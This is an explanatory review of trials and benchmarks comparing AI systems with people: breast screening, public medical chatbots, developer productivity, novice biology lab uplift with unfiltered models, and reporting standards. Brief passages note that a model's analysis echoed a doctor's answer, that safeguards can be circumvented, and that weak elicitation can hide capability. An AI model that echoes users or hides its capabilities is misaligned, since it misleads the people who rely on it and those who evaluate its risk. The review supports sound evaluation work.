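Random assignment makes the comparison with the consultants fair, but it did not cause the program's fall from 98% in earlier testing to 87% in the trial, which any prospective study could have found. The most likely cause is a difference in patients, because the earlier testing used particular datasets and the trial took children as they came to five clinics.

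The program worked in place of the consultants, so the trial can't show what they would have done with its advice. The program might have been a useful first filter, since it took a third as long as they did. But its sensitivity for cataracts was 90%, so a clinic that sent home every child it cleared would have missed one cataract in ten.

### Breast screening with AI support

A much larger Swedish trial, MASAI, tested AI in a working breast screening service. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI program Transpara (version 1.7) scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

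*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that found nothing and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
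|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper limit had to be below 1.20, which it narrowly was. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI support does not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than a fifth, but it does not establish that AI support lowers the rate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, which is true of the counts (82 against 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

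Non-inferiority is still a valuable result here, because the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The percentages work out to about 338 cancers found by screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably ones that a later screening would have caught, or that would never have harmed the woman. According to Lund University, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding those early may well save lives, but showing that would take more than two years of follow-up.

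### Members of the public with chatbots

The radiologists in MASAI never had to ask the program anything, but a chatbot's usefulness depends on the conversation someone has with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

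The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group produced 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
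|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then named one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition in somewhat under half of cases, which was more often than people with chatbots did. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, and overall 43% of those responses were right, give or take 2 percentage points.

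The table shows two separate drops in performance. The models brought up a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario, partly because participants left things out. Of the 30 transcripts Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

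The second and larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they picked out the good suggestions hardly better than chance. Listing fewer conditions also lowered their scores, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition.

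People at home can't realistically expect to match the 95% that the models scored alone, because doctors wrote the scenarios and included the facts that mattered, which no patient can be sure of doing. That score is also for the less important of the two measures, since someone with a severe headache mainly needs to know whether to call an ambulance. On that question the models alone were right only 56% of the time, so even a participant who conveyed everything and followed the advice exactly would have been wrong in more than 40% of cases.

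Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with another language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. Their results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. This is a reason for caution about studies like the one of MIRA, in which an AI played every patient.

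The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have taken less care than someone with a real headache would. That could have lowered scores in every group, but it doesn't obviously explain why the control group did better.

### Software developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which participants could judge for themselves how much AI helped them, and they got it wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers to work on large, mature software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5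 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The table shows how much task times changed when developers could use AI. The last two rows come from a second trial, which began in August 2025. The intervals are from an update by METR (2026).

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
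| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2 to +39) |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38 to +9) |
| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% (−15 to +9) |

The developers in the first trial believed that AI had reduced the time they took by a fifth, when it had increased it by nearly that much. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly well correlated with the actual times, so they were not bad at estimating in general.

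The raw difference was 34%. By chance, the tasks on which the developers could use AI were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the forecasts the developers had made before the coin toss, which reduced the difference to 19%. Random assignment makes groups equal only on average, so some imbalance is possible with 246 tasks.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI and knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and the tools' output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. The researchers had too little data to say how much each cause contributed, and they warned against applying the result to new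 projects or unfamiliar code.

The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Neither of its intervals excludes zero. METR believes the true saving was larger, because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

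Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. It would save her 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will find no saving, which is correct for the seven tasks she submitted but not for her work as a whole.

The comparison itself had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents on one task while working on another, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

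METR's update calls these data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speed increase, while a METR progress report from the same month states that recent models cause material acceleration. The first description fits the intervals better, but the second is plausible as a judgement that also draws on interviews and the likely direction of bias from missing data.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

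AI developers and governments worry that chatbots could help untrained people do dangerous biological work. Much of the evidence comes from written tests, and frontier models have outscored experts on some of them. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test, for which virologists wrote and reviewed 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the test's text-only questions and explains that the test measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish.

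AI also helps novices on such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models scored 27.7% on the virology test, while those with only the internet scored 5.1%. Across all the study's tests, having a model multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in summer 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions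 over eight weeks to work on tasks that together represented part of the process of producing a virus.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

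The trial had so little power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The team also combined partial progress and success on all the tasks in statistical models. These suggest that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that people with AI got further through the steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but because the team chose these analyses after seeing the results, they are weaker evidence than the one it registered in advance.

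### Why did the results differ from the test scores?

Chance is a serious explanation only for the laboratory trial, where nine people completed the sequence. Even there, chance doesn't fully explain why AI helped less than it did on the written tests. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16, as it did on those tests, about 23% of the people with AI should have finished. That is more than three times the rate without AI and outside the trial's interval.

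Part of the reason is that the tests left out practical skills. Even with a correct written answer, a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the work by hand and notice when something is going wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work as well as read about it. The virology test's questions are also worded by experts, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer.

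Tests of AI on software tasks have a similar gap. Around the time of its developer trial, METR also found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not capable. The two results are compatible. When Becker and colleagues tried AI agents on some of the projects from their trial, the agents often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. An automatic grader that checks only whether the code works would pass many of these attempts, but a developer would still have to finish them.

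The choice of people and tasks matters as much. The developers in the first trial knew their code so well that AI could add little, while other experiments on simpler or less familiar tasks had found that it saved time. How much a system helps depends on who uses it, which its test score does not reflect. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote describe, less experienced doctors gained a lot from AI and experienced ones only a little. When experienced doctors had been confident in their own diagnosis but changed it to agree with the AI, the change tended to be a mistake.

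The public chatbot trial is the clearest case of failed communication, but it can't show whether a better way of working with the chatbot would have fixed the problem. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 70 American doctors, gives some evidence that it can. It followed up an earlier trial in which GPT-4 had not significantly improved doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors using it. The new trial kept the same written cases and scoring but changed how the doctors and GPT-4 worked together. The doctor and GPT-4 each analysed the case separately, and GPT-4 then set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on every diagnosis.

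Doctors scored 75% without AI. Those who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 85%, a gain of 9.9 points (4.7 to 15), and those who gave their own analysis first scored 82%, a gain of 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow rather than a better model. Doctors without AI and GPT-4 alone both scored about the same as in the earlier trial, which makes this comparison more convincing than most between studies. But the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later got a second opinion. Their 6.8-point gain is therefore a before-and-after difference, and some of it could have come from looking at the case again. The 9.9-point gain doesn't have this problem, because it is a difference between two randomly assigned groups.

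The trial also found a weakness in using AI for a second opinion. In a sample of cases where GPT-4 had seen the doctor's answer first, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the answer. A doctor may therefore mistake a repetition of her own opinion for confirmation.

Differences in workflow may also explain why AI support held up in breast screening. The Swedish radiologists were doing their usual task on the usual images, and the program's score determined whether one or two of them read each scan. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes such tasks, where a system flags findings in images, from open-ended reasoning, where a doctor works out a diagnosis and a plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. Most uses of frontier AI are closer to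 open-ended reasoning.

### Which findings would survive a better model?

Developers have since replaced all the language models tested in these trials, so critics can fairly object that the results describe obsolete products. How much this matters depends on what caused each result.

It matters most for the developers' 19% slowdown, which is not a reliable estimate of the effect of current tools. Unreliable output was one of the likely causes, and Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable systems could speed up the same people on the same projects. The change from +19% to −18% is also larger than chance would easily produce, although only ten of the original 16 developers took part in the second trial.

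The developers' mistaken belief that AI had made them faster is more likely to last. A better model changes how fast people work, but it doesn't obviously help them judge how fast they would have been without it. Developers who now report very large time savings may be right that AI saves them time but far off about how much.

Newer public chatbots could hardly know more about the relevant conditions, since the models tested already named one 95% of the time. They could still help users much more if they ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. Google's AMIE got enough information from actors to diagnose them accurately, so the first of the two losses looks fixable. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users. Their finding that people did no better with a chatbot than without one may already be out of date, but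 they also found that exam scores did not predict how well people would do, and that is more likely to hold because exams leave out the steps where information was lost.

Breast screening is unusual in that researchers have compared two versions of the same program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* ran Transpara 1.7, the version in the Swedish trial, and the newer 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Under the Swedish rules, the share of those cancers read by only one radiologist would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. Among the interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the share with the top score stayed at about 45%. An upgrade would therefore probably keep AI-supported reading safe, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent more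 interval cancers.

The laboratory result is the riskiest to apply to newer models. The models tested often gave novices wrong answers on one of the tasks, the kind of fault that newer models tend not to have, though better written answers would help less with manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Even for the models of 2025, their interval includes the possibility that AI more than doubles the success rate.

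Updating a trial to test the latest model requires a new control group as well as a new AI group. Reusing the old control group would save money, but it would turn that group into a historical baseline and lose the advantage of random assignment. METR's experience suggests that people willing to work without AI are becoming harder to find.

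## How far the medical lessons apply to frontier AI

Medical trial methods suit a product that stays the same throughout a study, has one stated use and does harm mainly when it performs worse than its makers believe. Frontier models differ on all three points, and some of their results also need no human comparison group.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The agents proved that a fluid that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. OpenAI also published the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone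 can run that check without having to trust the company about the mathematics.

A human baseline would add nothing here. The problem had been on the institute's list since 2000 without an accepted solution, so a valid proof is enough to show that the system did something no person was known to have done. Small samples, hurried readers and generous graders can't affect that conclusion. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

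Readers can't tell from the proof where its ideas came from. OpenAI began the work after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed.

The proof also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. OpenAI says, in an account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that it set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and "a few other high-impact problems". Six prize problems were open at the time. If "a few" means three and Navier–Stokes was the only success, the success rate was one in nine, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 48%. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (word fragments), 170 billion of them on the other problems.

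Failed attempts do little harm when a computer can pick out the valid proof. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99.995% for 10,000. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, but they exchanged millions of messages, so their attempts weren't independent. A hospital can't do the same with a pneumonia program that is right once in a thousand readings, because it can't tell which reading is correct.

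The agents also had resources that most people lack when they type a single question into a public chatbot. Quanta Magazine reports that they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians and ran on a model the public can't use. OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars".

Few professional tasks have answers that a program can check. A program can verify the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but it can't verify a diagnosis or a business plan that way. Experts had to re-grade even physics questions with a definite answer.

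### Setups and models that change

In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The standard setup is fairer for ranking models because they all get the same software. The adapted setup gives a better estimate of what a model can do when someone puts effort into the setup, although software adapted to a test may also suit that test's peculiarities. In comparisons with people, if the AI gets a setup built around its needs, the experts should likewise have their usual tools, which many doctors in recent comparisons lacked.

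A new underlying model can make the software built around it unnecessary. Google's AMIE adds a second agent, a search of clinical guidelines and specialised training to a general model. The Decoder reports that these additions improved results a lot on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model used in the published study of disease management, but hardly at all when the researchers moved them to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several newer general models also did about as well as the full AMIE system on questions about medicines. By the time the study appeared, AMIE's additions were of little use with newer models.

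Studies that compare AI with doctors normally come out well after the models they test. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight prominent comparisons. The four that came out in 2026 all tested models first released in 2024.

If a 2024 model beat doctors in a fair comparison, its successors probably would too, though a developer can make a model worse at one task while improving it at others. A loss by the 2024 model is a poor guide to how 2026 models would perform. But testing a better model doesn't fix a weak baseline. The 34% that doctors scored on the management cases would be just as hard to interpret if a newer model scored 95%.

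Medical products change as well, and regulators don't demand a new trial each time. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised 258 AI devices in 2025, most of them through routes for modified devices, which rely on existing evidence. Of the devices that had clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from randomised trials. These authorisations set a precedent for accepting older evidence, but a modified mammography program still reads mammograms, while a new frontier model may do things its predecessor couldn't attempt.

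Faster grading would shorten the delay. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) identifies marking by physicians as the main bottleneck in studying clinical AI and reproducing published findings, and introduces an automated grader called PrecepTron. To develop and check it, the researchers collected 5,250 answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, along with 9,217 scores from 11 physicians. A reliable automated grader could mark a new model within days of its release. It could also re-mark the doctors' old answers, so that the historical baseline and the new AI score at least came from the same grader. However, the Center for AI Safety's automated judge agreed with people on older models but passed far too much of the work by newer ones. Physicians would therefore have to keep checking samples of the grader's marks.

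### When underestimating AI is the greater danger

A hospital that overestimates a diagnostic program may harm its patients, but a developer may leave the public unprotected if it underestimates a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The table compares two such decisions, using invented losses in arbitrary units.

| Decision | Cost of acting if the AI is not capable | Cost of not acting if it is capable | Act if the probability that it is capable exceeds |
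|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital lets the pneumonia program read films alone | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Developer adds safeguards against biological misuse | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The threshold is the loss from wrongly treating the AI as capable, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly treating it as not capable. Suppose a study leaves the probability that the AI is capable at 50%. The hospital's expected loss is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 if it lets the program read alone and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if it waits. The developer's expected loss is 0.5 with safeguards and 4.5 without them. On evidence of the same strength, the hospital should therefore act as if the AI were not capable, and the developer should act as if it were.

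The hospital should also look for anything that made the program seem better than it is, such as restrictions on the doctors, while the developer should look for anything that made the model seem less capable than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that readers of a model report often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's real limits or a weak effort to get its best performance. A developer may also report results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. These can look reassuring until someone finds a way around the safeguards. If the developer has published the model's weights, it usually can't take them back.

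The laboratory trial with novices is weak evidence both that AI helps and that it is safe. People with AI completed the core tasks no more often than people without it, but so few people finished that AI could still have more than doubled the success rate. A government that would act on a doubling can rule one out only if the whole 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates lies below 2. Non-inferiority trials use the same logic, which requires someone to choose the margin in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly asks developers to state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern.

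Too much caution can also do harm. Leaving a good screening program unused can lead to deaths, and unnecessary safeguards can obstruct legitimate research. If leaving a good pneumonia program unused did 3 units of harm instead of 1, the hospital's threshold for using it would fall from 90% to 75%. Anyone who demands equally strong evidence for every claim about AI is in effect assuming that the harms from mistakes are the same for every decision.

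### One model with thousands of uses

Regulators judge a medical device for a stated use, such as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults. A general model has no such limit, and people use the same one to draft contracts, repair software and ask about a headache. Burden points out that users can also combine tasks at will, for instance by asking for the solution to an equation as a poem in Latin.

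He adds that the number of cases needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If tasks differ in subject, language, length and difficulty, with ten levels of each, there are 10,000 combinations. A test with 40 cases for each combination would need 400,000.

Medicine alone is too broad for one trial. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes MedHELM, a test suite that covers 121 medical tasks. It also describes NOHARM, a test of harmful recommendations. Models' safety on NOHARM correlated only moderately with their scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge. A model that knows a lot of medicine can therefore still give unsafe advice more often than its exam results suggest.

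These questions can arise even when developers don't intend a medical use. Kucharski describes a paper in which general models, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, beat two products built for medicine on popular medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which makes one of those products, replied that the benchmarks were contaminated.

Burden proposes measuring capabilities, the underlying properties that explain a system's scores, as an alternative to endless testing. For example, researchers would estimate the largest maze a system can reliably solve, rather than report that it solved 80% of a set of mazes. Adding easy mazes to the set shouldn't change that estimate, and researchers could use it to predict how the system would do on mazes outside the test. But they would need to know what makes a task hard for the system, and human difficulty can be a poor guide. In the freelance projects,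 for example, AI did no worse on jobs that had taken people longer.

Hospitals face a milder version of the problem when they hire a doctor, since they don't run a trial of each candidate. They rely on exams, supervised practice and a record of past work. Exams are informative because people who pass them have usually learned other skills too, such as questioning a patient. Passing is much weaker evidence of those skills in a language model. In the trial of public chatbots, exam scores did not predict how well people would do with a model's help. A developer can still show that its model matches radiologists on chest X-rays, or lawyers on contract review, but no single study can support calling a model "human-level" without specifying the task.

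### Three proposals for better claims

*Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024) finds that many such claims lack specificity, context and empirical grounding, and it offers advice to authors, journal editors and peer reviewers. Advice to editors might have changed several of the abstracts that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed. It is less useful for frontier AI, because companies announce many results on their own websites, where no journal editor can require changes.

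*STREAM (ChemBio)* is written for those companies. A developer that uses a human baseline should report how it recruited the people, how it got them to perform, and what they scored. The second item would cover the payment, time limits and tools that affected doctors' scores in many comparisons. If the developer has no human baseline, it should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. This allows for results that need no human score, but stops developers from leaving out the baseline without comment.

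Under the standard, developers should also account for changing systems by reporting the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to get the model's best performance. They should say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. If publishing some detail would be dangerous, an independent body can examine it and confirm in the report that it has done so.

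Better reporting doesn't improve a weak test, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* says explicitly that it covers only the quality of the reporting. A company could fully satisfy the item on human baselines by disclosing that its baseline came from only three graduate students. The first version also applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, although the paper suggests it would be fairly easy to extend.

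According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), the comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* argues that current benchmarks are inadequate and calls for standardised tests, based on tasks that reflect the complexity of real clinical work, before hospitals deploy such systems.

ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, a public test with a similar name, illustrates how this might work. It starts with NOHARM, whose 100 cases come from real consultations in which a generalist asked a specialist for advice. The model being tested writes a management plan, and several language models grade it against rubrics written by specialists. A full run costs roughly $125 to $400 for a large model, which is cheap enough to repeat with every new version.

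NOHARM avoids two weaknesses of the management rubric on which o1-preview scored 89%. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for harm as well as benefit, so a model can't safely raise its score by recommending everything. The ARISE Network also runs the test at several response lengths to measure how much length affects scores. In 22.2% of cases, the worst of the 31 models in the original study gave advice that could cause severe harm.

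However, it is hard to see how such a test could establish superintelligence. Specialists decide which actions are right, so a perfect score means a model agrees with them. If it recommended something better that none of them had thought of, it would gain nothing and might lose marks. A second planned part of the leaderboard has the same limit, because it scores answers by how an expert panel responded. To show that a model exceeds specialists, researchers would need an answer that doesn't depend on specialists' opinions, such as a biopsy result or what later happened to the patient.

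In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue that tests of agents should assess their reasoning, the safety of the steps they take and their use of resources, as well as the final answer. Kather's group helped to develop MIRA, which ordered far more blood tests than the doctors it outscored. An agent that reached the right diagnosis by ordering every available test would score well on accuracy but badly on use of resources.

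### Should the test be of people working with AI?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to making AI compete with experts. They write that AI researchers usually consider a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. They believe this steers developers towards products that replace people, which could increase inequality and leave people with less control over their lives. They would rather measure how much more a person can achieve with the AI.

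Their economic argument is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence of how strongly benchmarks influence developers. Employers who want cheaper labour would give developers a reason to automate work even if every benchmark tested teams.

A stronger part of their case is that the most accurate AI is not always the best one to work with. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that people struggle to predict when a highly complex model will fail. Suppose one pneumonia program is right on 90% of films and makes its mistakes unpredictably. Another is right on 86% and wrong on the other 14%, which are all the films that show a pacemaker. A radiologist who can't tell when to overrule the first program, and so always follows it, will be right 90% of the time. With the second, she can read the pacemaker films herself. If she is right on 84% of those, her total is 86% plus 84%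 of 14%, or nearly 98%. She does better with the second program, even though the first is more accurate on its own.

Contests also don't measure abilities that matter in joint work, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring these, along with the quality of the result, the person's workload, whether the person trusts the AI when it deserves trust, and whether people learn from working with it. For a first study, they suggest giving software developers real problems from open-source projects and testing their unaided skill before and after they use AI.

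They acknowledge that such studies are slow and expensive, and suggest saving money by testing early versions with AI models that imitate users. They warn that these simulated users probably under-represent fatigue, bias and the variety of real people. The warning is justified, because the simulated patients in the trial of public chatbots did not predict well how real people would do.

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that testing AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks" of misuse. That may be true for a skilled user who can correct the model's mistakes. But the novices in the laboratory gained much less from AI than people had expected from its scores on written tests. A test of AI alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risks, depending on who would use the system.

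### The case for still testing AI alone

Kulveit and colleagues recommend testing AI alone as a fast, cheap first check, with human participants reserved mainly for systems close to deployment. They also accept that a self-driving car needs to be tested alone. The same reasoning applies to agents that do a whole job without supervision, since a score for a human-AI team wouldn't reflect how customers use them.

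Three medical trials in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* give another reason. Each tested doctors alone, doctors with AI, and the AI alone.

| Task | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 written cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 5 written cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 302 published puzzles | Google's PaLM 2, specially trained | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

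In every trial, doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but never higher than the AI alone. On the six diagnostic cases, doctors using GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than doctors without it and 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. A study that compared only the two groups of doctors might have concluded that the model was of little use.

The result doesn't mean that hospitals should remove the doctors, because the test used tidy written cases. According to the supplement, most such studies don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. The gap may also come from how the doctors used the model. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, a better workflow brought doctors with GPT-4 close to the model's own score. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a study of how people appraise medical evidence, in which people and AI together were more accurate than either alone.

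Only a study that tests people alone, AI alone and the two together can distinguish these cases. If the team beats both the person and the AI, each is contributing something. If the AI alone does best, either the task doesn't need the person or the person needs a better way of working with the AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose a software study that would compare people alone, AI alone and two kinds of team. They also want to measure how skilled participants are at working with AI, because a team score from beginners could badly understate what experienced users would achieve with the same model.
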